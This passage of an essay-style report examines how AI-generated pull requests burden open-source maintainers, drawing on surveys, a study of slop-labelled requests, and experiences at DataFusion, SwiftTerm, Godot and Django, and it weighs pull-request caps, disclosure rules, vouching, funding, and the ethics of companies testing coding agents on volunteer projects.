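|---|---|---|
| Maintainers who say contributions have grown | 59% | 69% |
| Maintainers' estimate of the share of pull requests that are AI slop | 25% | 31% |

Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64 percent of maintainers of large projects (those with more than 50 contributors) said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. It also reports that burnout had replaced code quality as the main concern among these maintainers.

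The slop figures are maintainers' impressions, not counts, and a maintainer can't always tell careless AI work from careless human work. The sample was also small. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports 234 respondents, some of them contributors rather than maintainers. Even if all 234 had been maintainers, the 59 percent would have a margin of error of about six points, and the figures for large projects are even less certain. The Linux Foundation used an online form and offered respondents a discount on its training courses. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to fill in the form.

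Respondents to the survey who use AI also said it roughly halved the time they spend writing code and cut their review time by more than 40 percent. This can be true even though reviews in large projects have become slower, because if each review takes 40 percent less time, a two-thirds rise in submissions cancels the saving.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted pull requests that maintainers had explicitly marked as slop. They searched the titles and labels of pull requests in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 requests, the earliest from July 2024.

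| Month | Requests marked as slop |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13 |
| October 2025 | 50 |
| January 2026 | 62 |
| May 2026 | 342 |
| June 2026 | 327 |
| July 2026 | 335 |

Part of this rise may come from the growing use of the word "slop" and of labels that contain it. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any of these requests, and half of those had four or fewer. Two projects accounted for 42 percent of the total, with 454 requests in transformers, a machine-learning library, and 291 in click, a Python library for building command-line tools. The monthly totals therefore depend heavily on activity in these two projects and on how their maintainers label requests.

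The count by Raskin and colleagues doesn't contradict the survey's estimate of 25 percent. They treat it as a minimum because most maintainers probably close a bad request without labelling it. But the count suggests that the heaviest burden falls on a few projects.

The median slop request changed 37 lines in two files, and maintainers who refused one typically closed it in about six hours. Reviewing all 1,786 would have taken about 890 hours over two years, even at half an hour each. That is under 12 hours per affected project on average, but about 227 hours for transformers alone. Requests that nobody recognised as slop probably took more time in many projects.

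The study also recorded why maintainers marked or closed the requests. These were the ten most common entries, and one request could have several:

| Maintainers' reason | All projects | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
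| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Fix was wrong | 64 | 56 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most requests had no stated reason, although their table lists only 439 of these. Either way, maintainers often called a request "slop" for reasons other than whether the code worked. They cited the AI policy more than twice as often as an incorrect fix, and in 117 cases they said only that the work looked AI-generated. Some of those judgements may have been wrong. Only 4 percent of authors protested, but someone who spent a minute on a request might not bother to defend it even if the code was good.

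Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 requests. Raskin and colleagues contrast this with a merge rate of about 85 percent in a study from before AI coding tools. The comparison is weak evidence about AI, because maintainers had labelled these requests as unwanted.

### The queue at Apache DataFusion

At Apache DataFusion, a query engine used to build databases, the number of open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer of 2026 to 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours. At half an hour each, 500 requests would take 250 hours to review, or almost a year for someone who can spare five hours a week.

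The requests also took up computing time. DataFusion used to run its automated tests on machines shared with other Apache projects. Jobs there had started within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they waited more than seven hours. The project now runs the tests in contributors' own copies of the code, on their GitHub allowance, and the wait is back to minutes. This seems fair, since someone who decides to submit 12 patches should use their own allowance to test them.

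In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) writes that he used to believe anyone who took the trouble to learn the project deserved a careful review. He couldn't keep to this once pull requests arrived faster than the project could review them. He now thinks most of the new ones took little effort to produce. He describes getting what looked like unedited AI replies to his comments within minutes, while long-standing contributors waited weeks for his attention. Projects he considered more important also made less progress. Reviewer time per merge doesn't measure the contributors' wait or the lost progress.

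When maintainers insist on changes, the merged code can be much better than the submission. One DataFusion request began with more than 1,200 changed lines and ended with 191. Its merge is good evidence about the final version but little evidence about what the AI first produced. Lamb also warns that maintainers increasingly seem to approve work just because a coding agent approved it. He now rechecks some approved requests before they merge.

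### A maintainer who welcomes AI-written patches

Miguel de Icaza has had a better experience with SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. He estimates that about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that early AI fixes covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year they have become roughly right. Users who would once have sent a bug report now send a detailed patch, and he is grateful even when it needs more work.

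The improvement may come partly from a change in which patches he saw. He found many of the early ones by browsing other people's copies of SwiftTerm, and some were experiments that nobody had submitted. The later ones came from people who thought them worth submitting. Still, better models probably explain much of a change this large, and curl's maintainers saw a similar improvement in security reports.

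SwiftTerm's contributors also seem to differ from many of DataFusion's. De Icaza assumes that each request comes from someone who ran into a real problem while using the library. Lamb found accounts that had sent requests to more than 20 repositories in 30 days, so their owners probably did not use all of that software. He too now gives priority to users, because they can judge whether a change helps and have a reason to finish it, so the two maintainers disagree less about AI-written code than their experiences might suggest.

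De Icaza has two AI tools review each patch before he reads it line by line. They find architectural flaws that would take him hours to trace. He also repairs some abandoned patches himself. He says he is happy to pay for the tools, but this means a volunteer is paying AI companies to help check work their products may have written.

### Limits on open pull requests

Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit how many pull requests a person without merge permission can have open at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, 2026). In August, GitHub extended the setting to whole organisations (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). DataFusion chose a limit of three, the same number proposed for LLVM.

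A cap on submissions gives contributors a reason to submit only their best work. Suppose an agent has written 12 patches, 4 of them good, and the project's reviewers accept 80 percent of good patches and 20 percent of bad ones. Without a cap, the contributor submits all 12 and can expect a merge rate of 40 percent. With a cap of three, a contributor who can recognise the good patches submits three of them and can expect a merge rate of 80 percent, even though the agent hasn't improved.

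If the contributor picks three at random, the expected rate stays at 40 percent. A cap therefore improves submissions only if somebody reads them before they are sent. Anyone comparing a project's merge rates before and after a cap should allow for this, because the later rate also depends on how well the submitters chose.

The limit also lets people submit more when maintainers close requests faster, because each closed request frees a place for another. Someone allowed three open requests can send 12 a day if maintainers close every bad one within six hours, but only three a week if they leave them open for a week. The limit won't stop someone who sends one patch to each of many projects, either. It works best against a single account that floods a single project, which is what DataFusion had experienced.

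### Disclosure rules

Many maintainers want to know when AI wrote a contribution. In a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation for cloud-computing projects, over half of respondents thought contributors should always have to disclose AI use, and another 20 percent thought so for some cases. With that information, maintainers could decide how closely to review the work. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to name the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line.

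Many contributors still don't disclose AI use. About one in five in the Linux Foundation's survey never mention it. In the slop study, contributors disclosed it at the start in only 13.9 percent of requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6 percent. Maintainers had singled out these requests, and undisclosed AI use may have been one reason, so the sample isn't typical of AI-assisted work. Many projects also have no written rule on AI contributions. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, notes that only 35 percent of projects in the survey formally allow them, and Zorz adds that about one in ten ban them.

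When contributors label AI-written work honestly, researchers can find and count it, which makes a merge more useful as evidence about AI. If the label also prompts closer review, a merge of labelled work is stronger evidence than a merge of unlabelled work. But labels lose this value when projects automatically refuse labelled work. De Icaza submitted a small, tested fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed how he had made it, and the project rejected it under its AI rules. His team keeps another 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy of the engine. He argues that such rules punish people for being honest and encourage others to say nothing.

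He is right about the incentive, but Godot receives far more unwanted work than SwiftTerm. Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, called the flood "increasingly draining and demoralizing", according to ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?*. Godot's volunteers can quickly apply a rule about who wrote the code, but they lack the time to judge whether a contributor understands a patch. A project could reduce the harm by letting established contributors submit disclosed AI work, though newcomers would still have a reason to hide theirs.

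### Closing a project to strangers

Some projects no longer accept unsolicited work. By February 2026, maintainers on GitHub could restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, and the terminal program Ghostty was moving to contributions by invitation. Jazzband, a group of Python projects with open membership, shut down this year after a decade. It blamed floods of pull requests and AI-generated spam, ITPro reports.

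Milder measures include closing for weekends or holidays, which *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026) recommends to tired maintainers. Wiles is on the steering council of Django, a framework for building websites. Django has an automated check that closes requests that break its contribution rules and explains how to fix the requests. Wiles says the check works surprisingly well and stresses that the explanation should be kind, since the person who submitted the request may be a future contributor.

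A project closed to outside contributions produces no evidence about strangers' work. If the busiest projects close first, the merge rate could rise because the remaining projects have more time to review or because they have lower standards. Automatic closures also make the rate harder to interpret, because a pull request closed for a missing section in its description counts as a rejection even though no maintainer has judged the code.

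Rejections can also disappear from public view. In May 2026, GitHub introduced a way to archive closed pull requests, which hides them from the public but keeps a record for moderators (Mitchell, 2026, *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*). Maintainers can use it to take spam off display. But suppose a project merges 40 of 100 requests and archives 30 of the 60 it refused. An outside researcher will find 70 requests and calculate a merge rate of 57 percent instead of 40. This kind of loss already affects research, since seven requests in the slop study vanished after the researchers collected them but before they read them. Projects could prevent inflated merge rates by publishing a monthly count of hidden requests, without showing their contents.

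### Vouching for newcomers

Vouch, a tool by Ghostty's creator Mitchell Hashimoto, blocks people from participating until a trusted maintainer vouches for them. Lamb applies the idea less formally when deciding what to review. He favours requests from users, previous contributors, and people whose GitHub accounts are over a year old and show a reasonable history of work elsewhere, as well as requests that other contributors have approved.

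These filters probably raise the quality of submissions, but they also change what an acceptance means. Suppose 80 percent of a vouched contributor's patches are good. Reviewers trust that person and read quickly, accepting 95 percent of the good patches and 60 percent of the bad ones. An accepted patch from that contributor has an 86 percent chance of being good. Suppose also that 20 percent of strangers' patches are good, and that reviewers read them carefully, accepting 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. An accepted patch from a stranger has a 50 percent chance of being good.

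The vouched contributor's merged patch is more likely to be good than the stranger's, but review added only 6 points to what was already known about the vouched contributor, compared with 30 points for the stranger. If an AI company submits its agent's patches through well-known contributors, the merges may therefore mainly show that those contributors are good at choosing and correcting patches.

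Such filters make it harder for newcomers to contribute. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and Lamb admits that his priorities create a chicken-and-egg problem, since people need accepted work to earn the attention that would get their work accepted. He is confident that motivated people will find a way, and some will, but a project can lose good contributors without knowing it. If maintainers reserved a few hours a month for randomly chosen requests from strangers, they would help newcomers and get better evidence about work that no one has vouched for than the rest of the queue provides.

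### Money for reviewers

Asking submitters to send less doesn't give an overworked project more reviewers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an article for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, in which six authors point out how unevenly money is spread. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, DataFusion's parent organisation, took in about $2.4 million. At $60 an hour, Apache's entire income would pay for only about 20 full-time reviewers across all its projects.

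Funding can make acceptance stronger evidence because reviewers with more time can catch more bad work. But the terms of payment matter. A maintainer paid for each merge has a reason to accept bad patches, and one whose salary depends on an AI company may hesitate to reject that company's work. Paying maintainers for their time, through a foundation that doesn't report individual verdicts to the donor, would largely avoid both problems, though they still wouldn't be completely independent if the donor could withdraw the money after a bad year.

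### Is it fair to test a product on volunteers?

An AI company can learn a lot by sending its agent's patches to live projects and counting the merges. Open-source projects invite contributions from anyone, and maintainers are free to refuse them. Human contributors also act out of self-interest, hoping to learn or find a job, and GitHub says there is nothing wrong with those motives. A good patch also benefits the project. Google, for example, says its agent CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025.

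A project gains overall only if enough of the submitted work is good. Suppose a useful patch saves the maintainers ten hours and each review takes 30 minutes. If one patch in ten merges, they spend five hours reviewing to save ten. At one in 20 they break even, and below that the company's test takes more of their time than it saves. LLVM's rule against "extractive" contributions expresses a similar idea.

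But a favourable average doesn't mean that maintainers have consented. Projects invite work meant to improve them, and a licence to copy the code doesn't entitle anyone to a maintainer's time. The company also learns how good its product is, even from patches the project refuses, and doesn't share that benefit. The slop study found 13 requests that maintainers considered a misuse of the repository, such as trying out AI tools on somebody else's project or advertising a service. That is a small number, but a maintainer usually can't tell why someone sent a patch.

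Helping a person also differs from evaluating a product. Lamb used to give newcomers priority because the project needed programmers and teaching them helped build its community. A beginner's poor first patch could be worth an hour of his time if the beginner stayed, but an agent that a company runs for a week won't join the project afterwards. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that when fifteen maintainers discussed AI at the EuroPython conference in 2026, they kept returning to the loss of human connection. For many volunteers, that connection was part of the reward for reviewing.

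A developer who uses an agent to fix a bug in software they depend on doesn't need special permission, provided they follow the project's rules and can answer questions. A company that submits patches in order to measure its agent should meet a higher standard:

- It should ask the project beforehand, explain the purpose, and agree on a maximum number of patches.
- A person should read each patch before submission, answer questions, and remain available to fix faults after a merge.
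- It should pay for all review time at the same rate, whatever the verdict, unless the maintainers prefer a donation to the project.
- Maintainers should be able to stop the test at any time without losing payment for work already done.
- It should publish every result, including refusals, and say how many projects declined to take part.

Paying for the reviews would not be expensive. Reviewing 200 patches at half an hour each would take 100 hours and cost $10,000 at $100 an hour. If one patch in ten were merged, that would be $500 per merge. A company that thinks the evidence isn't worth $10,000 can hardly expect volunteers to do the reviews for free.

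Asking projects for permission first weakens the evidence in some ways. Projects that agree may be friendlier to AI than those that decline, and maintainers who know they are taking part in a test may read more carefully. METR's blind review reduced the second problem, but it took place in private copies of the projects. Hiding the AI's role in a live project would break many projects' disclosure rules. If the maintainers agree, a company could instead label every patch as AI-written and conceal only which model wrote it. It could then compare two of its models fairly on the same project, but it couldn't compare AI work with human work this way.
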